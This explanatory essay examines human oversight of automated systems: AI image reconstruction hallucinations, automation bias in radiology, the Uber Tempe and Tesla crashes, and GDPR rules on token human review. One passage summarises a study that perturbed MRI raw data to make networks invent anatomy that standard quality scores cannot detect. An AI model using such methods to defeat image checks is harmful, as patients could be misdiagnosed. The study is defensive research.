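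Collecting all these measurements is slow. Çukur, Dar and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*, explain that long scans limit how many patients a hospital can treat and give each patient more time to move and blur the image. Scanners therefore skip some measurements. At an acceleration factor of three, they collect a third of the full set, and the standard calculation then produces overlapping, ghostly copies of the anatomy.

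An image of 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 unknown values. With a single receiving coil, a threefold faster scan supplies about 34,000 measurements, so many different images fit them, as with an enlarged phone picture. Extra coils in different positions supply some of what is missing. For the rest, the software looks for the image with the lowest total of two penalties:

mismatch with the measurements + λ × implausibility

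The number λ sets how much weight plausibility gets. In older methods, engineers wrote the rule for plausibility by hand. A neural network instead learns what anatomy usually looks like by training on thousands of existing scans.

CT scanners send X-rays through the body from many angles. Using fewer angles or a weaker beam exposes the patient to less radiation but leaves gaps or more noise in the data, which a neural network can fill in or clean up in a similar way.

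AI can shorten scans considerably. *Rapid and robust quantitative cartilage assessment for the clinical setting* (2025) reports that a network shortened a knee scan by about 40%. *MR-Imaging in Osteoarthritis* (2023) cites a study in which scans that took half the usual time were as good for diagnosis, but warns that researchers had mostly judged rebuilt images by their appearance. A faster scan can also be more accurate if the patient would have moved during a longer one.

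### An extra groove and a missing tear

In 2020, research teams competed to rebuild MRI scans from a quarter or an eighth of the measurements. Radiologists ranked the results by how well they showed disease. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) reports that some entries contained hallucinated detail and still had high scores for image quality. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) adds that hallucinations affected many of the best-performing models, and that abnormal structures could look normal in the rebuilt scans.

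One image from the contest shows a sulcus, a groove between the folds of the brain, that the patient did not have. In a knee scan from other research, a network removed the signs of a torn meniscus, the pad of cartilage that cushions the joint. The missing tear is probably the more dangerous error, because a doctor can order another test if she sees something odd, but has no reason to if the knee looks normal.

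*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) shows a CT image in which a network drew two loops of bowel where the patient had one. The authors, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), define a hallucination as an error that looks plausible. They argue that an AI device could harm patients more than an older one even if it made fewer serious errors. Radiologists recognise the streaks and ghosts that conventional methods leave, but the second loop of bowel became obvious only when the image was compared with one from a complete scan.

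### Why quality scores miss invented anatomy

Engineers usually score a rebuilt image by averaging its differences from a complete scan, or by measuring how similar the two are in structure. Both methods score the image as a whole, so a small error barely changes the result. For example, a false groove 40 pixels long and 2 wide covers less than 0.1% of a 320 by 320 pixel image.

In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (February 2026), Buğday, Saeys and Peck tested whether such scores could reveal hallucinations when no complete scan exists. They altered the raw data from brain and knee scans to make two widely used networks draw a short white line that wasn't there. The changes were too small to see in the unprocessed image, but the networks often distorted the surrounding anatomy as well. They then compared each network's image with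 a conventional reconstruction of the same data. On three standard measures, the scores of faithful and hallucinated images overlapped almost entirely, so no cut-off could reliably separate them.

Buğday and her colleagues caused these errors deliberately. They suggest that ordinary noise could have the same effect, but the experiment does not show how often this happens.

A test can do better if it examines small areas and has a complete scan for comparison. FDA researchers proposed one in March 2026. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, cut the rebuilt image and the complete one into matching patches and separate the coarse detail in each patch from the fine. At each level of fineness they calculate:

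match = overlap between the patches / √(strength of one patch × strength of the other)

A value of 1 means a perfect match. Coarse detail nearly always matches, and the finest detail, which is mostly noise, never does, so invented anatomy tends to show up in between. For CT, the program flags a patch if the match falls below 0.5 before the detail is a third as fine as the pixels can show. The researchers set that limit using patches in which they had already identified hallucinations, with advice from a medical officer.

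They also tested the method on four brain images of children, divided into 196 patches.

| How the image was made | Patches flagged | Structural similarity score (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete scan, conventional method | 2 | 0.96 |
| Half the measurements, conventional method | 22 | 0.95 |
| A third of the measurements, conventional method | 60 | 0.92 |
| A third of the measurements, neural network | 43 | 0.93 |

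The network did better than the conventional method at the same speed. But it fell far short of the complete scan, even though its similarity score was only slightly lower. Its training scans came from adults, so it might have done better on adult patients. In a separate test on CT images, a newer network got better standard scores than an older one but had more patches flagged. The older network also made some fat look like air, and air in the wrong place can suggest a perforated bowel.

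The method misses some hallucinations and flags some harmless differences. It also needs a complete scan, and a patient who has had a fast scan doesn't have one. A manufacturer or hospital can therefore use the method to decide whether to adopt a network, but a radiologist can't use it to check a particular patient's fast knee scan.

### What switching the enhancement off brings back

Granstedt and colleagues point out that a radiologist who thinks conventional smoothing has blurred a lesion can turn the smoothing off. Software can offer a similar option for AI reconstruction if it keeps the raw measurements. *Evaluation of a deep learning-based reconstruction method for denoising and image enhancement* compared shoulder scans of 38 patients, rebuilt from the same data with and without a neural network. Two radiologists found nearly the same shoulder problems in both versions, with agreement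 of 0.95 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and rated the network's images as clearer.

That is reassuring about the network, though 38 patients are too few to include many rare conditions. Both versions also came from the same shortened scan, so they could have agreed even if that scan had failed to record a small tear.

Incomplete measurements limit what a radiologist can achieve by switching off the AI. The owner of a Pixel phone who rejects an enhanced photograph gets back the picture her camera took, while a radiologist who switches off the network gets a noisier image made from the same incomplete measurements. Comparing the two images may expose a suspicious detail, but only another, slower scan can supply the missing measurements, which with CT means more radiation.

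She also needs a reason to ask for the other version. A patient's symptoms may give her one, for example if his knee keeps locking but the image looks normal. Without such a clue, she has little more control than someone who receives a sharpened photograph from a stranger. The people who choose how many measurements to skip and who approve the network have much more control.

Engineers can limit the damage by preventing the network from changing anything the scanner measured. Granstedt and colleagues describe ways to do this but note that these methods also stop the network from removing noise. The network can still invent detail in the unmeasured part, where there are no measurements to check it against.

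### What happens when the advice is wrong

A program that reads scans usually suggests a reading and leaves the decision to the radiologist. She can look at the same image and disagree, so she seems to have real control. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines how radiologists use that control. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, and assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, they were shown a category that they believed an AI system had suggested.

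The researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions in the experiment were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, much more often than those of real products, and nobody's health depended on the answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that radiologists can be misled, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how many of its patients would be affected.

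An AI program can also mislead doctors by failing to mark a cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking experiment in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. For cancers the program missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the program and 39% with it. The researchers had included an unusually large number of difficult cases and AI errors. Still, a doctor's ability to reject the program's marks does not help her find a cancer it left unmarked.

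The evidence that training helps is thin. In a randomised trial that Sánchez also describes, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model's suggestions. Those whose suggestions contained serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. People also defer to human experts. In an earlier experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

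### Polyps that doctors find without AI

Doctors who get used to AI help may also perform worse without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can mark possible growths on the screen in real time.

According to Sánchez's account, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors performed 795 of them in the three months before AI came into routine use and 648 in the three months after. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. Patients in the two periods may have differed, especially if doctors began to choose which procedures to do with AI. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a decline,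 but a comparison over six months in one country can't rule out other causes.

A prospective Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

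| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss or gain of skill in either group from before to after AI use. However, some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase, and the results are compatible with a modest loss.

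The two studies measured different things, and neither settles the question. The practical risk for a hospital is that the software fails or a doctor moves somewhere without it. Sánchez suggests regularly checking how well doctors perform unaided, though nobody knows yet how often a hospital would need to do this.

### What MASAI found in 106,000 women

The best evidence that AI can improve a doctor's reading comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of these examinations went to a single radiologist.

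The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the group screened by two radiologists without AI, and the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. A method can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the researchers waited two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening.

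*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they could. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower with AI, 82 against 93, but chance could explain the difference.

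The trial also measured sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), compared with 73.8% without AI. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening, about 1.4 per 1,000 women, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and diagnosing those would lead to needless treatment. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers, which can spread, so needless diagnosis is less likely to explain the whole gain. MASAI did not measure how many women were treated needlessly or how many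 died of breast cancer.

The examination felt the same to women in both groups. A woman would not notice whether one or two radiologists had read her images, or that a program had decided how many.

### Why MASAI succeeded where the experiments failed

MASAI is consistent with the experiments in which radiologists followed bad advice. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist gets 75% of mammograms right on her own and, as in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 79.7% with correct advice and 19.8% with wrong advice. If the advice is wrong in 30% of cases, she gets 62% right and would be better off without it. If it is wrong in 2%, she gets 78.5% right. On these figures, the advice helps as long as it is wrong less than about one time in 13.

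The 75% is invented, but the arithmetic shows why measurement matters. An experiment that concentrates on AI errors shows what a doctor does when the program fails, while a screening trial measures the overall result across all cases. MASAI also followed the women long enough to count many of the cancers that both the program and the radiologist had missed, which asking radiologists whether they felt in control would not have revealed.

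The two studies also divided the work differently. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, radiologists received a verdict on the whole mammogram. In MASAI, the program directed a second radiologist to the riskiest examinations and marked places that a radiologist could inspect. Sánchez proposes that AI helps most when its output is easy to check in this way. That fits the results from mammography and colonoscopy, but nobody has tested it directly.

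It may also matter whether the radiologist or the program judges first. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), a German study of 461,818 women, describes a "safety net" that applies only after the radiologist has read the images. If she finds nothing suspicious but the program rates an area as highly suspicious, it shows her the area and prompts her to reconsider.

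This alert appeared in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077, just under half. They were clearly not approving everything the program suggested. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group. The radiologists chose when to use AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

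The same software also labelled low-risk examinations "normal" in the worklist before radiologists read them. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations and 30 seconds on unlabelled ones. Among examinations that the software classified as normal, radiologists who could see the label found about 1.3 cancers per 10,000, and those who couldn't found about 2.3. These rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers, and radiologists may have used the AI viewer for easier cases. But the difference is in the direction expected from automation bias.

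Swedish researchers went further in a study called ScreenTrustCAD. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the program acted as an independent third reader and the radiologists did not see its results, so its mistakes could not influence the first two judgements. If its score was high enough, the examination went to a conference of doctors even when both radiologists had passed it. None of these studies changed only the order of reading, so it is uncertain how much of the benefit comes from that order.

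### When the doctor is the weaker reader

All of this assumes that the doctor's judgement is worth protecting. If the program reads scans better than she does, her corrections may make the result worse. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a program that, working alone, outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors diagnosed written cases with a median score of 76% when they could use the language model GPT-4 and 74% when they couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors mostly failed to benefit from its better answers. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so the gap may now be wider.

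The German study provides the best evidence for this objection from real screening. In the AI group, doctors recalled 1,905 women for further tests although the program had labelled their mammograms normal. Twenty of them, about one in 95, had cancer. The alerts that doctors accepted led to 541 recalls, and more than one in three of these found cancer (204 cases). Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the "normal" examinations, screening in the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than in the other group, compared with 17.6% more when radiologists read everything. Recalls would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower.

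The extra reading mattered a great deal to the 20 women. But 1,885 others went through the worry of an unnecessary recall, and radiologists spent time on normal images that they could have spent on difficult ones. On this evidence, a programme could reasonably stop having doctors read the lowest-risk mammograms. Doctors already accept something similar when screening people with diabetes for damage to the retina. In a trial of 900 people, an autonomous program caught 87.2% of cases with no specialist checking the images.

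Keeping a doctor involved in case the program fails works when an error is visible in one image, but some failures show up only across many patients. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers later evaluated it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not calculate these figures.

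Keeping a doctor involved can also make her responsible for errors she had little chance of catching. Sánchez notes that under malpractice law she may be liable for following a wrong AI recommendation or for rejecting a right one. The body that handles negligence claims against England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

Hospitals can use radiologists' time better by having them read a random sample of the examinations the program labelled normal, without seeing the label. They could also count interval cancers, as the MASAI trial did. Someone would need the authority to switch the program off if the results got worse.

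## Drivers who supervise partly automated cars

When a partly automated car fails to react to a pedestrian, the driver has to notice the failure herself and may have two or three seconds to act. A radiologist who doubts a program's reading, by contrast, can look at the scan again or order another one. Although partly automated cars are consumer products, their errors can kill people who never chose to use one.

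SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly and take over when necessary. At Level 4, the car drives itself within set limits, such as the streets of one city, and nobody has to be ready to take over.

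### The last six seconds in Tempe

The best-documented failure of this kind of supervision involved a test car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber wanted the system to drive its whole route alone, but the system was unfinished, so the company paid an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit behind the wheel and intervene if needed.

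The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
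| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
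| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off because the operator is steering | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Its sensors had followed her for more than five seconds, but each time the program reclassified her, it discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new, stationary object while she walked across the road. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. This is a failure of tracking because her steady movement towards the car's lane did not affect what the car did until the last moments.

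The recorded speeds put the car about 22.2 metres from Herzberg when the program predicted the collision. It was travelling at 19.3 metres per second, so stopping in time required a deceleration of:

speed² / (2 × distance) = 19.3² / (2 × 22.2) ≈ 8.4 m/s²

The car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, but Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s². If braking within the cap could not prevent a crash, the program did not brake hard even to reduce the impact. Uber had chosen these limits, and the one-second delay, to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. It relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

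Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit Herzberg, though more slowly. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly to stop its radar and Volvo's from interfering with each other. Volvo's system would have acted 1.4 seconds before impact. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the car missed her in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

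By the time Vasquez looked up, she could do almost nothing, because drivers usually need more than a second to recognise an unexpected hazard and start braking. The car had come out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg about 240 feet ahead under streetlights. But an operator watching the road would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, the NTSB calculated.

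### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 26.5 seconds straight on the road where the crash later happened. She had already completed the route 73 times with the system driving.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have affected, contributed to the crash. It criticised Uber for rarely reviewing recordings from the cameras that pointed at its operators. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It also lacked adequate safeguards against automation complacency, the inattention that develops when people monitor a machine that seldom fails.

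In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

Uber's changes after the crash show how much control the company already had. It put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system. When an operator looks away for several seconds, the system alerts the operator and reports it to a supervisor. Uber also rewrote the software to store an object's previous locations. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

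### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A year after the Tempe crash, a Tesla that its owner was driving on Autopilot killed someone in Florida. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, George McGee's Model S hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. The Tahoe then struck two people, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

McGee ran a stop sign at 65 miles per hour while reaching for his dropped phone, according to Quimbee's summary of *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.* Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two people, but McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. McGee admitted he had been careless but testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let drivers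 use Autopilot on a road it was not designed for, and that its marketing had led people to trust the system too much.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation supports the appeal, arguing in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury found the driver primarily responsible and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not industry standard. The Chamber's case page still listed the appeal as pending in August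 2026.

The foundation's first point is weaker than it sounds, because fault percentages divide the responsibility for one crash, whereas punitive damages concern how badly a company behaved, and a company can repeat the same bad decision in every car it sells. The Chamber's objection is harder to dismiss. If other carmakers also let drivers use such systems on unsuitable roads, Tesla could reasonably ask why it should be punished for its design as well as held liable.

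### Testing the moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person closest to the machine takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash so that the people inside absorb less of the force. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves.

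The idea is that the person had little control and takes blame that largely belongs to others. In Tempe, the claim about blame is mostly right. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, although other people had decided to suppress the brakes, switch off Volvo's system and remove the second operator. The claim about control is only partly right. She had no control over those decisions and almost none in the final second, but she could have watched the road.

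The Florida case fits less well because the blame reached the manufacturer. The criminal court could decide only whether Vasquez was guilty, but the civil jury could divide the fault between the driver and the manufacturer. The jury assigned most of the fault to McGee, but the total it awarded against Tesla was far larger than the company's share of the compensation. If the appeal court upholds the verdict, carmakers will have a strong financial reason not to rely on a warning to the driver.

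### Drivers who chose to look away

Both drivers could have avoided being distracted. Uber prohibited its operators from using phones and trained them to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Vasquez placed her phone in the console before she set off. Her choice to watch a show seems to make her responsible in the same way that choosing to drink makes a drunk driver responsible. McGee could have left his phone on the floor. If he had reached for it in an ordinary car, hardly anyone would have blamed anyone else, and a Tesla driver who has been warned to keep watching the road has less of an excuse.

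This argument is convincing about the two drivers. The overseer Sterz and colleagues describe, whose mind inevitably wanders during a dull shift, deserves much more sympathy than someone who starts a television show. But the argument does not settle what the companies owed other people on the road. Although a driver controls where she looks on a trip, a manufacturer can observe thousands of drivers and predict that some will look away.

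*Finding windows of opportunity* (2025) followed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The car reminded inattentive drivers to pay attention and could eventually slow down and lock them out of the system. The drivers learned how the sequence of reminders worked and used the gaps for other activities. Fourteen people are too few to show how common this is, but the result suggests that drivers can learn to satisfy a safeguard without supervising the car.

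When a jury divides fault by percentage, the shares have to add up to 100, but moral responsibility doesn't have to be divided this way. Vasquez can be fully to blame for watching television, and Uber can also be fully to blame for never checking whether its operators did.

### What Tesla drivers say about their own control

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) tested tracking and tracing in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, using interviews with 103 users of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. They analysed the 99 interviews in English.

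To assess tracking, the researchers checked whether four safety features behaved as Tesla describes and whether drivers felt safe with them. Lane-keeping and blind-spot monitoring met both standards in more than 80% of the relevant passages. Accounts of emergency braking and collision warnings were mixed. One driver's car had braked for a vehicle that stopped suddenly when the driver hadn't noticed, but others described "phantom braking" for obstacles that did not exist, or a car that would have driven over a piece of wood on the highway.

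To assess tracing, the researchers looked at whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel, stayed alert, were ready to correct the car and accepted responsibility for it. Drivers generally knew the rules and accepted responsibility, but did not always follow the rules. One rested both hands under the wheel on highways and jiggled it whenever a prompt appeared, much as people click through approval prompts in software. Many were more careful with Full Self-Driving Beta than with Autopilot because they trusted it less, and one described being "hyper aware" while using it.

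Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system fully satisfies the conditions for meaningful human control. Their evidence on tracing is limited because they followed Tesla's instructions in treating the driver as the accountable person, although someone involved in the design can also meet the original condition. Anyone who suspects that drivers are a moral crumple zone would dispute that choice. The researchers also recruited drivers mainly through online Tesla groups and left out the expectations of pedestrians and other road users.

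Drivers can feel safe even when the car does not do what they want. In an earlier paper on the same interviews, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) found 26 passages in which drivers felt safe about the car's braking. In seven of them, the car had not braked as the driver wanted. One driver felt "very safe" because they habitually kept a foot on the accelerator, ready to override sudden braking. That is a sensible response to phantom braking, but pressing the accelerator can also override the car's speed control, as it did in McGee's car.

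Tesla has since moved Full Self-Driving from Beta to a "supervised" phase. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that people widely saw the Beta version as more error-prone. A better system should make fewer mistakes, but if attention falls as trust rises, drivers may be less ready for the mistakes that remain. Whether the roads become safer depends on which effect is larger, which interviews can't measure.

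### Turning the two conditions into a design

To help engineers decide what to change, Calvert proposed a general method in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (February 2025). The engineer first maps everyone who can influence a system. The user and any remote supervisor are closest to it, designers and trainers are further away, and regulators and society are the most distant. For each of them, the engineer asks what they can control, whether they know enough to do so, and what happens if they fail.

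The method also distinguishes two ways control can improve. A driver or a learning system may get better through experience, or someone outside the car may change the software, the training or the rules. Uber made the second kind of change after the crash. If Uber had drawn such a map beforehand, it would have shown that one person was the only protection against several known weaknesses in the software.

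Calvert expects users to become more capable of control with experience. The evidence from Tempe and the new Autopilot users suggests that experience can also make them worse supervisors. A design based on this method would therefore need to check what drivers are learning.

Calvert acknowledges that tracking is harder to build into the framework than tracing, because somebody still has to specify which human reasons are relevant to each system and test whether the system responds to them. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, attempts part of this by translating human reasons into a form that software can process and adding a layer that evaluates the car's planned path against them. Such a layer could help when a car passes too close to a cyclist, but it could have helped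 Herzberg only if the car had also predicted where she was going.

### Driverless taxis

Another solution is to stop asking the person in the car to supervise. A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the destination and can ask the car to pull over, but the company controls the driving. It writes the software, decides where the cars may go and employs the remote staff who help when a car gets stuck.

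Waymo, the largest US operator, publishes comparisons in which its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would over the same distance.

The company produces these comparisons itself, and the results depend on which human drivers and roads count as comparable. The comparisons are also much weaker evidence about deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a fleet has to drive hundreds of millions of miles before anyone can distinguish a lower death rate from luck. But the difference in injury crashes is large enough that modest flaws in the comparisons would not remove it. On this evidence, a passenger with almost no control over the driving can be safer than someone who drives herself.

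Waymo compared its cars with human drivers, not with people supervising a Level 2 system, so the comparison doesn't show that Tesla drivers would be safer if they stopped watching the road. Waymo designed its cars to drive without a person ready to take over. Teslas that still need a supervising driver would only lose a safeguard if that driver stopped paying attention.

Control by a company also creates risks. A driverless car might treat police cars blocking the road as obstacles to drive around, where a human driver would normally understand why they were there. Cars that run the same software can repeat such an error across a whole fleet, whereas a human driver's misunderstanding affects only her own driving.

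A regulator can also correct a fleet much faster than it can change the habits of millions of drivers, such as reaching for a dropped phone. For example, it could bar a company's cars from freeways but let them continue on city streets if their record there was good.

When there is no driver to blame, responsibility for a crash should be easier to trace to the company. That could change if Waymo began to rely on its remote staff to catch dangerous errors. A worker who had to watch several cars at once, with only seconds to respond, would be in a worse position than Vasquez was.

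## Officials and managers who sign off automated decisions

An official who signs off a program's decision to stop someone's benefits has minutes to think, rather than the seconds a driver has, and can usually read the file. In Europe, her signature matters legally because whether a person or a machine made the decision can determine whether it was lawful and what the claimant may demand afterwards.

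A manager may sign off an automated decision without exercising any judgement. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the US labour relations board that the company's system tracked warehouse workers' productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon said that supervisors could override it. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) compares that arrangement with a new Californian law. From 1 July 2027, employers there may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and if they rely primarily on one, a person must first corroborate its output. The monitoring and scoring can continue, so that person may have only the system's own numbers as evidence.

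### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A dismissal or a refused loan would normally count as such an effect, while a film recommendation would not. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

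Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If one click by an employee took a decision outside its scope, the article would protect hardly anyone. European regulators have therefore warned organisations against "fabricating human involvement", in guidelines that the Dutch data protection authority quotes in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, so accepting a finished result is not enough. The US Copyright Office similarly considers that choosing a picture does not make someone its author.

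*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the theory of computation to distinguish ways of involving a person. Two of them can be written as formulas:

result = program(file)

result = person(program(file))

In the first arrangement, a person may watch, but nothing she does affects the result. In the second, the program sends her one question at the end, and her answer becomes the result. The paper also describes a closer arrangement, in which the program repeatedly requests her input and uses it as it runs.

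The second formula shows why an official needs the claimant's file as well as the program's score. If two claimants both score 87 and she sees only the scores, she cannot tell them apart, however conscientious she is. If she confirms every score, her work has the form of the second formula but produces the same results as the first.

### When a credit score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans but doesn't lend money itself. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, who had a poor score, and OQ then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

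In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection, because the credit agency knew how it had produced the score but could say it had decided nothing, while the lender had made the decision but could not explain the score. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first interpretation of Article 22 of the GDPR.

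Under the ruling, an agency can't avoid Article 22 just because an employee somewhere else signs the refusal. The ruling could also affect companies that sell fraud scores or rankings of job applicants. But the court gave no figure for "strongly", and the test can't easily distinguish a lazy lender from a careful one. A loan officer who studies every file and finds that the score is nearly always right will refuse about as many low scorers as one who follows the score without opening a file.

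### The Uber and Ola drivers

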